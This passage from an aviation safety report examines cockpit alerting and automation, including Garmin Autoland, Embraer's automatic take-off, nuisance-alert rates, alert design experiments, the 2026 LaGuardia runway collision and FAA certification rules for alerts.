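Having the autopilot follow TCAS II advisories does not make the advisories any better. If TCAS II gives a needless climb advisory on a parallel approach, a pilot who can see the other aircraft may sensibly continue and land, but the autopilot would start climbing.

### Emergency autoland

Garmin Autoland takes over a small aircraft when the pilot can no longer fly. A passenger can activate it by pressing a button, or it can engage by itself. It then chooses an airport, flies there, broadcasts radio messages, lands and stops. Daleo (2026) reports in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* that more than 2,500 aircraft had the system by October 2026, with only one recorded activation in a real emergency.

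That activation came on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air over Colorado suddenly lost cabin pressure. The two pilots put on oxygen masks, and Autoland engaged automatically because the cabin air had become too thin, according to AIN (2026). The pilots remained conscious but left Autoland on, citing their emergency authority as the crew in command. It landed them safely near Denver.

The flight is good evidence that Autoland can complete a real emergency landing, but it is less reassuring about how the system assesses the pilots' condition. The system automatically broadcast that the crew were incapacitated, which AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* describes as wrong. The false report probably did little harm, because it gave controllers a reason to clear other traffic. The pilots also had a reasonable case for leaving the system on, since low oxygen can impair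 judgement before people notice.

Autoland takes on a far broader task than Auto GCAS. This is easier to accept because, without it, a crash is almost certain when the pilot is unconscious and no one else can fly. An autoland system that worked only nine times in ten would still save most people in that situation, but the same failure rate would be intolerable if the pilot were fit to land.

### Automated take-off

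Embraer's automatic take-off system for the E195-E2 airliner would act on ordinary flights. It engages when the pilots push the thrust levers to the take-off position. The pilots keep the aircraft straight on the runway with some assistance, then the system raises the nose, controls the bank angle and flies the initial climb. Embraer says that more consistent take-offs would let airlines carry more payload from short runways. The company announced on 30 November 2026 that Brazil had certified the system, as Airways Magazine's *Embraer Wins Brazilian Approval for E195-E2 Automatic Takeoff* reports.

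The FAA has not yet approved it. The agency's existing standards allow for differences between pilots but not for an automatic system's errors, so in October it proposed special conditions. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Sets Rules for Embraer’s Automatic Takeoff System*, sets out the main ones:

- With both engines working, automation could add no more than 1 per cent to the take-off distance.
- After an engine failure, the distance could not exceed the published figure, even allowing for expected system variations.
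- Embraer would have to show that the system does not produce unsafe flight characteristics.

The Air Line Pilots Association objected to Embraer's automatic takeoff system on 27 November. In a letter quoted in *Pilots' Union Opposes Embraer's Automatic Takeoff System* (Ryan, 2026), the union says the system takes pilots out of active control, "converting the pilot into a monitor of an automated maneuver". It wants the FAA to require an immediate override, as well as visible and audible alerts if the system fails. It also asks how the system would cope with wind shear and engine failures, and says nobody has provided data to support the claimed safety benefit.

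The union's point about monitoring is strong, because automation here adds the time a pilot needs to notice a failure and respond. At 140 knots, an aircraft covers about 700 feet in three seconds, so it would use that much more runway if the nose did not rise on time and the pilot took three seconds to notice and pull. The 1 per cent limit covers normal variation in a working system, and is only 50 feet on a 5,000-foot take-off. A late response to a failure would matter most on the short runways where the system is meant to be most useful.

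### The price of a wrong action

When a system acts by itself, an error can move the aircraft instead of only distracting the pilot. On the two 737 MAX flights that crashed, software acting on data from one bad sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. More sensors reduce the risk but don't remove it. In 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 with three angle-of-attack sensors twice pitched down in cruise, injuring more than 100 people, because a flaw in its flight-control software let through false data from one of its computers.

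Whether automatic action is worth this risk depends heavily on how often the system acts needlessly. Suppose there are two imminent crashes into terrain per million flight hours, and alerts would prevent 60 per cent of them (both figures are invented). An automatic system that prevented 98 per cent would save 0.76 more aircraft per million hours than alerts would.

| Needless activations | Number in a million hours | Gain disappears if this share cause a crash |
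|---|---|---|
| Two an hour, as in the Cessna test | 2,000,000 | 1 in 2.6 million |
| One in 10,000 hours | 100 | 1 in 130 |

At the Cessna rate, even an extremely small chance of harm from each activation would cancel the benefit. At the lower rate, automation is better unless its mistakes are very dangerous. This difference is the strongest argument for acting late and keeping the task narrow, because a system that recognises only one kind of danger can be tuned to activate rarely and correctly.

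Automation can also take away practice. In November 2026, a US safety group warned that over-reliance on autopilots and declining hand-flying skills contribute to fatal crashes into terrain (Walsh, 2026, *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents*). Auto GCAS hardly adds to this problem, because most pilots will never need it to recover their aircraft. Automated take-off could take away practice on every flight, so airlines using it would need to schedule manual take-offs. In the experiments on degrees of automation, people also tended to cope worse with failures when automation had been doing more of the work.

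Responsibility is harder to settle. The ability to override the system keeps the pilot formally in command, but it would be unfair to blame a pilot for failing to correct a wrong action within two seconds. The King Air crew had time to decide to leave Autoland on, so it is reasonable to hold them responsible for that decision. When a pilot does not have enough time to decide, the manufacturer has to show that the system is safe even if the pilot does not correct it quickly.

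An easy override is also risky, because a disoriented pilot may feel certain that a correct recovery is wrong and fight it. In some accidents, pilots kept pushing the nose down while terrain alerts sounded. Requiring the pilot to deliberately press a switch, rather than letting any push on the stick cancel the recovery, would lower that risk while still letting a clear-headed pilot stop an incorrect recovery.

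## Which alert designs work, and how are they approved?

Alerts seem to work best when they are hard for a busy crew to miss and give the location of the threat or the action to take. Most of the evidence comes from accidents and from short experiments in which people were expecting an alert. US approval rules require useful features, such as cues for two senses, but set no minimum for how often crews must respond correctly.

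### One display for many alerts

By the 1970s, airliners had so many separate warning lamps and sounds that the FAA commissioned guidelines from Boucek, Veitengruber and Smith, published in 1977 as part of *Aircraft alerting systems criteria study*. To address the problem, the industry introduced central displays, EICAS and ECAM, in the early 1980s.

FAA guidance now calls for grouping most warnings and cautions in one area, with advisories on the same display. It also allows a "collector message", which replaces several messages when the combination needs its own procedure. For example, losing two hydraulic systems requires a different checklist from losing one, so a single message for the double failure helps the crew find the right one. *Consideration for Alerting* (2013), a US Department of Transportation compilation of FAA rules and guidance, includes both.

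Central displays probably help, but it is hard to measure how much. Qantas Flight 32 had one, along with five pilots and plenty of time, so the display's effect can't easily be separated from theirs. Mumaw's accident review can't be used to measure the effect either, because its list of hazards leaves out the hydraulic and electrical failures that these displays handle.

For alerts outside the central display, Mumaw's review does trace how Boeing added flight-path alerts one at a time. Early 737s had no alert for low airspeed. Aircraft that entered service in 1982 had a visual one, and in 1989 the 747-400 added an alert that used a second sense, yet the new generation of 737s in 1998 had only a visual alert. Crews on the 737 could also confuse the horn for low cabin pressure with the one for a wrong take-off setting. In 2011, after a fatal accident in 2005, Boeing added a light to distinguish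 the two.

Mumaw attributes much of this delay to a belief that pilots were already watching speed and bank angle closely. Designers therefore treated these alerts as less necessary than alerts about equipment hidden in the wings or fuselage.

### Ranking alerts and silencing some

When two spoken alerts are due at once, the equipment must play one first. An FAA standard for terrain warning systems, reproduced in the US Department of Transportation's *Alert Functional Elements* (2013), ranks 23 alerts and routine callouts by priority. A warning that the aircraft has entered wind shear ranks first. The callout for V1, the speed beyond which a crew normally continues a take-off, ranks fifth, just above the one for engine failure, and "Bank angle" ranks 22nd.

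A fixed order keeps the crew from having to sort out overlapping voice alerts, but it doesn't reflect how serious each problem is on a particular flight. Six of the accidents and incidents in Mumaw's review involved steep banks. The bank alert's low rank may have made no difference in those cases, because rank matters only when two alerts are due at once.

Inhibits can remove many nuisance alerts, as in the Cessna test, but they can also silence an alert that a crew needs, as in the Washington collision. Before approving an inhibit, a regulator needs an estimate of how many alerts about real hazards it would silence, as well as how many nuisance alerts it would remove.

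### Alerts that show how likely the hazard is

A likelihood alert has two or more levels that indicate how strong the evidence is. For the conflict detector in the earlier base-rate example, splitting the alerts at the stricter threshold gives two very different groups.

| Level | Alerts | True alerts | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Conflict likely" | About 550 | 91 | 1 in 6 |
| "Conflict possible" | About 9,550 | 8 | 1 in 1,200 |

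The operator now knows which alerts to check immediately, although the detector is no better than before. The risk is that operators will learn to ignore the lower-level alerts and miss the eight real conflicts among them.

Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz introduced the idea in *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (1988). Participants did a tracking task while judging whether a set of numbers contained a signal, with help from a colour-coded or spoken likelihood alert. These alerts could improve how people divided their attention without necessarily adding to their workload. A 2002 study by St. John and Manes on making unreliable automation useful also reported a benefit.

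Later results are mixed. The three-level alert that Wickens and Colcombe tested gave no overall benefit. In 2014, however, Wiczorek and Manzey found that people trusted a likelihood alarm more than an ordinary one, complied with it more and did better on both tasks. Performance was best when participants could check the alarm against the underlying data. This suggests likelihood alerts are most useful to people who can check them quickly, as controllers with a radar display often can.

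Under US rules, the colour of a cockpit alert shows how soon the crew must respond, not how likely the problem is. A weak sign of an imminent collision may need an immediate response, while a near-certain fault in a spare pump may not. Using amber for "possible" and red for "likely" would confuse urgency with likelihood, so a cockpit designer would need to show likelihood in some other way.

Alerts already in service that have more than one level, such as the terrain caution that comes before "Pull up", are mostly graded by urgency. The NTSB wants control towers to have conflict alerts coded by severity, which would apply a similar idea to controllers.

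### Words that locate the threat or give the action

After the Washington collision, the NTSB recommended spoken alerts that give another aircraft's position. These alerts should help pilots find the other aircraft sooner, though the agency's simulation did not test this.

The case for telling pilots what to do is stronger when they are likely to choose the wrong action. In four of the six steep-bank events that Mumaw reviewed, the pilot rolled further away from level. A voice saying "Bank angle" identifies the problem but doesn't tell the pilot how to correct it. In 2016, Boeing engineers working with Mumaw described an alert with guidance on the controls, nearly three decades after the company first offered a spoken bank-angle alert.

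A spoken instruction is wrong whenever the system chooses the wrong action, so it brings back the risk of over-trust. It also takes time to say and can overlap with radio calls. FAA guidance reserves voice alerts mainly for conditions the crew must understand without looking at another display.

### Sound, light and touch

Recent experiments have measured how much these choices affect reaction time. In *Cognitive Response Efficiency Under Varying Audiovisual Display Modalities of Flight Deck Warnings*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) triggered four types of warning at random in a flight simulator.

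| Warning message | Average response with voice | Average response without voice |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1.42 s | 1.53 s |
| Flashing | 1.43 s | 1.65 s |

Adding a voice saved 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. Flashing saved no time, and the researchers suggest it may add to mental effort even though it attracts attention. Their computer model of a pilot had predicted that a voice would save much more time, about half a second, which is a reason to test designs on people as well as in models.

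*Effects of Acoustic Design Parameters of Aural Alerts on Reaction Time* (2026) reports an experiment in which 30 participants heard tones, voices and combinations of the two. Shorter sounds with shorter gaps produced faster reactions, especially when a tone was combined with a voice, though the gains shrank as the sounds became more compressed. Participants also reacted faster to an urgent voice than to a monotone. In its guidance, the FAA warns against a tone of panic, so designers need a voice that conveys urgency without alarming the crew.

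These gains are small compared with the failures that lead to accidents. At landing speed, an aircraft travels less than 50 feet in 0.2 seconds. A crew absorbed in a difficult approach may miss an alarm, as some pilots did in the wind shear experiment. Participants in a reaction-time test are waiting for the next sound, so the alert they respond to fastest isn't necessarily the one that a busy crew will notice.

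Accident records provide some evidence that pilots notice alerts they can feel more reliably than alerts they only hear. In Mumaw's review, crews near a stall apparently noticed the shaking control column, while some crews seemed not to hear a terrain warning. The comparison is imperfect because the hazards differed and a shaking column is also noisy. But the pilot flying usually has a hand on the column, and its vibration does not compete with speech on the radio.

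Stronger signals can also do harm. FAA guidance recommends building up each sound over 20 to 30 milliseconds to avoid startling the crew, and keeping the number of distinct tones below ten. It also recommends limiting blinking, because too much makes the signal less noticeable.

### Displays that explain the problem

An alert is little use if the crew cannot work out what it means for the flight. For instance, a message that an electrical generator has failed does not by itself show which airports the aircraft can still use. Reitsma (2025), in *Elevated Levels of Automation for Aircraft System & Flight Plan Management*, tested displays that show how failures and weather affect the route, altitude and available airports.

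Thirty-two airline pilots worked through four scenarios. With the new displays, they made better-informed decisions, but not faster ones. Part of the improvement came from the displays drawing hazardous weather on the map. With current equipment, pilots had to work out the hazardous area from a list of coordinates, and their mistakes caused them to overlook usable options.

Pilots also showed signs of over-relying on the displays. They sometimes avoided an airport or area because of its colour without fully understanding the reason, much as the red runway marks influenced pilots in the diversion experiment. Reitsma suggests training pilots to verify the information but acknowledges that this could use up the time that automation saves.

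A display that explains an alert should therefore make the evidence for that alert easy to check. After a faulty sensor reading, for example, it could show the conflicting values side by side and mark the one the system rejected. The crew could then see why the system reached its conclusion and check it against their other instruments.

### Alerts for runway collisions

Runway alerts involve several of these problems at once. The most serious US runway incursions rose 44% in 2025, even though the total fell slightly (Ryan, 2026, *Severe Runway Incursions Jump 44% in 2025*). A crew about to land has only seconds to act, yet vehicles and other aircraft are close to the runway all the time.

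Older cockpit systems monitor only the pilot's own aircraft. They warn if it is lined up with a taxiway, the wrong runway or a runway that is too short. Honeywell's newer system, SURF-A, also detects other traffic. It combines satellite positioning with ADS-B broadcasts to find aircraft that could cause a collision within 30 seconds, according to Insurance Journal (2025). The pilots get a spoken alert and the words "Traffic on runway" on their displays, without waiting for a controller to notice the conflict and warn them.

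Thirty seconds before touchdown, an airliner flying at 130 knots is about 1.1 nautical miles away. At a busy airport, the previous arrival may still be leaving the runway, or a departing aircraft may be accelerating along it, but either will normally be gone in time. The system therefore has to predict whether the runway will be clear when the airliner arrives, because an alert every time the runway was occupied would interrupt many safe landings.

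If 1 landing in 100 produced a nuisance alert (an invented rate), a pilot who makes 300 landings a year would hear three a year, compared with roughly one collision-avoidance advisory every nine years on the European figures. Some of the nuisance alerts would make the pilot abandon a safe landing and fly another approach, which uses fuel and adds to the traffic. After a few of them, the pilot might hesitate before responding to a real conflict.

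Boeing's own project was still in development in October 2026. AeroSillage's *Incursions de piste* (2026) describes a near-term alerting system and a more autonomous one for later years. It warns that constant false alarms would make such a system a distraction. Airbus is working on similar technology.

Honeywell expected FAA approval for SURF-A in 2026. In July, Honeywell Aerospace (2026) announced that Aeromexico intended to install the company's newest runway safety technology on more than 100 aircraft. These plans show commercial interest, but the important safety figures are how many real conflicts the system catches and how many needless alerts it gives per thousand landings.

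### What the alerts did at LaGuardia

On 22 March 2026, a CRJ-900 regional jet from Montreal hit a fire truck while landing at New York's LaGuardia Airport. Both pilots died, and 39 people went to hospital. The truck was leading a group of vehicles across the runway to another emergency. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026) gives the timeline.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
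|---|---|
| 33 | Red runway entrance lights come on at the crossing. |
| 20 | The controller clears the truck and the vehicles behind it to cross. The jet is at about 130 feet. |
| 17 | The truck starts moving towards the runway. |
| 12 | After an instruction to another aircraft, the controller tells the truck to stop. |
| 7 | The jet touches down as the truck passes the line where vehicles should wait. |
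| 4 | The controller again tells the truck to stop. |
| 3 | The red lights go out. |
| 0 | The jet hits the truck. |

The tower had a surface surveillance system, ASDE-X, which should alert controllers to runway conflicts, but it gave no alert. None of the seven emergency vehicles had a transponder, and they were so close together that their radar returns kept merging. The display showed only two targets for the whole group, and the system could not establish a reliable track for the truck.

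A better track might have produced an alert, but the controller recognised the danger within about eight seconds of giving the clearance. The tower alert would have gained much time only if it had sounded almost as soon as the truck moved.

The red lights did work. They are designed to warn anyone about to enter a runway that an aircraft is approaching, without a controller having to act. They stayed on for about half a minute, including most of the truck's drive towards the runway. The truck was almost on the runway when they went out, as designed, two to three seconds before the jet reached the crossing.

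The NTSB has not yet explained why the truck's crew continued past the lights. The controller had cleared them, so they faced a conflict between a person and an automatic system, as the Tupolev's crew did at Überlingen. Familiarity with the lights, the rush to an emergency or inattention could also have contributed. The preliminary evidence does not show which of these factors played a part.

The truck's turret operator remembered hearing the spoken instruction "stop stop stop" but not knowing who it was for. He understood when he heard "Truck 1 stop stop stop", and then noticed that the truck was already on the runway. His account supports putting the recipient's name at the start of an urgent call, though it is one person's memory of a few seconds.

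The truck also carried a tablet that could alert the crew when they approached a runway but could not detect an impending collision. A runway-approach alert would be equally valid on every authorised crossing, so it could give a driver little reason to doubt a clearance.

SURF-A in the jet would probably not have detected the truck either, because it depends on ADS-B and the truck was not broadcasting its position. Even if the truck had carried a transmitter, the alert threshold would have been difficult to choose. An alert 17 seconds before impact would have left time to abandon the landing, but the truck was then moving like any vehicle approaching the waiting line. Seven seconds before impact, it was clearer that the truck was going to cross, but the jet was touching down 1,450 feet from the crossing at 128 knots. Stopping in that distance would have required a deceleration of about half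 a g from the moment of touchdown, which is more than an airliner can normally manage on a wet runway.

Alerts in the vehicle could help because a truck can stop much faster than a jet. The Phoenix airports plan to study SURF-A in ground vehicles (Daleo, 2026, *3 Phoenix Airports to Test Runway Safety System for Ground Vehicles*). At LaGuardia, the truck was more than 400 feet from the runway 13 seconds before impact, so a driver who understood a collision alert at that point would have had room to brake.

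### What US authorities have asked for

In 2000, the NTSB asked the FAA for a system that would warn flight crews directly about runway conflicts. In its report on a 2023 near-collision at Austin, the NTSB complained that the FAA had concentrated on equipment for controllers instead. In 2024, it replaced the old recommendation with two new ones, also nonbinding, which are listed in its *Runway Safety*. It asked the FAA to help develop cockpit alerts for traffic on runways and taxiways, then to require them in newly certificated airliners.

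The FAA has also considered requiring the older systems that monitor the pilot's own aircraft, and in September 2023 it asked an advisory group how to do so (FAA, 2023). A subgroup of the Investigative Technologies Aviation Rulemaking Committee recommended requiring them on newly built large airliners and said that they need not meet the formal definition of an alert. That exemption would make existing products easier to install. The systems would not have helped at LaGuardia, because the jet was landing on the correct runway.

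After the LaGuardia collision, senators introduced the Runway SAFE-T Act to improve training for vehicle operators, extend surface safety technology to more airports and make existing FAA money available for the work. In September, Daleo (2026) reported in *Bipartisan Airport Runway Safety Bill Clears Senate Committee* that the bill was heading to the full Senate. The separate ROTOR Act compromise would do more for the cockpit than this bill, because the ADS-B receivers it requires could also supply data for runway alerts.

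### What the approval rules require

The FAA approves alerts on new airliners under 14 CFR 25.1322, which sets the three levels of urgency, their colours and the two-senses requirement. An alert must let the crew identify the problem and work out what to do, if anything. The crew must be able to detect and understand it in all foreseeable conditions, including when several alerts are active. The alert must disappear when the condition that triggered it ends.

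The manufacturer must rank alerts within each level where necessary. The crew must be able to acknowledge and silence the attention-getting part of a warning or caution, unless another rule requires it to be continuous.

The rule also requires the design to minimise the effects of false and nuisance alerts and to prevent inappropriate or unnecessary alerts. If the alerting system fails and produces an alert that interferes with flying, the crew must have a way to suppress it that they are unlikely to use by accident or reflex. The cockpit must then clearly show that the alert is suppressed.

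A second rule, 25.1302, applies to cockpit equipment more generally. Manufacturers must show that a trained crew can use the equipment safely for their tasks, both alone and with other equipment. Its behaviour must be predictable, and the crew must be able to manage the kinds of error that can reasonably be expected in service. FAA guidance on this rule describes a problem that 25.1322 might miss, in which a cockpit has too many sounds even though they all follow the same sensible design principles.

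Together, the two rules cover most of the known problems. But neither sets a maximum rate of nuisance alerts or a minimum share of crews who must respond correctly, so the manufacturer and the FAA have to decide what rates are acceptable.

### Would a better test be practical?

Mumaw argues that certification relies heavily on the opinions of pilots and other experts, with few experiments, and gives too much credit for the mere presence of an alert. He bases this criticism on professional experience, not a survey of certification files. Boeing's incomplete simulator test for the 737 MAX partly fits the criticism.

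Expert opinion is still useful for finding confusing words, unreadable text or similar sounds, but it poorly predicts whether a busy pilot will hear an alert, because the expert is listening for it. Designers can use Mumaw's five steps to decide what to measure instead. For example, a runway alert could be tested in a simulated landing in gusty wind, with a truck unexpectedly crossing the runway.

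| Step | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Noticing | How many crews react to the alert, and how quickly |
| Understanding | Whether they know what is on the runway |
| Choosing the action | Whether they abandon the landing or brake, as the situation requires |
| Ranking it | Whether they act before answering a radio call or a less urgent alert |
| Carrying it out | Whether the aircraft avoids the truck |

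The test should also include needless alerts and missed hazards. To find a realistic rate of needless alerts, the manufacturer could run the software on months of recorded airport traffic. A simulator session is too short to reproduce a year of occasional needless alerts, so researchers would need to test pilots again after they had used the system in service.

The main obstacle is the number of crews a test needs. If 20 crews out of 20 responded correctly, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14 per cent. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent would take about 300 crews with no failures. Testing that many crews for one alert is expensive, but airline pilots already attend regular simulator training, so airlines could include an unannounced test and pool the results.

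In April 2024, the FAA's advisers called current guidance on cockpit alerts "woefully out of date" and asked for research on new standards (Holder, 2024, *Findings and Recommendations*). The FAA had proposed a project to run from mid-2024 to late 2025, but its funding was no longer confirmed. The advisers warned that without this research, manufacturers might develop conflicting designs while the FAA was still working out how to judge them. In August, the FAA (2024) agreed with the recommendation to give the work high priority. The advisers expected that the research could take several years, so manufacturers may seek approval for new runway alerts and AI-based displays before the standards are ready.
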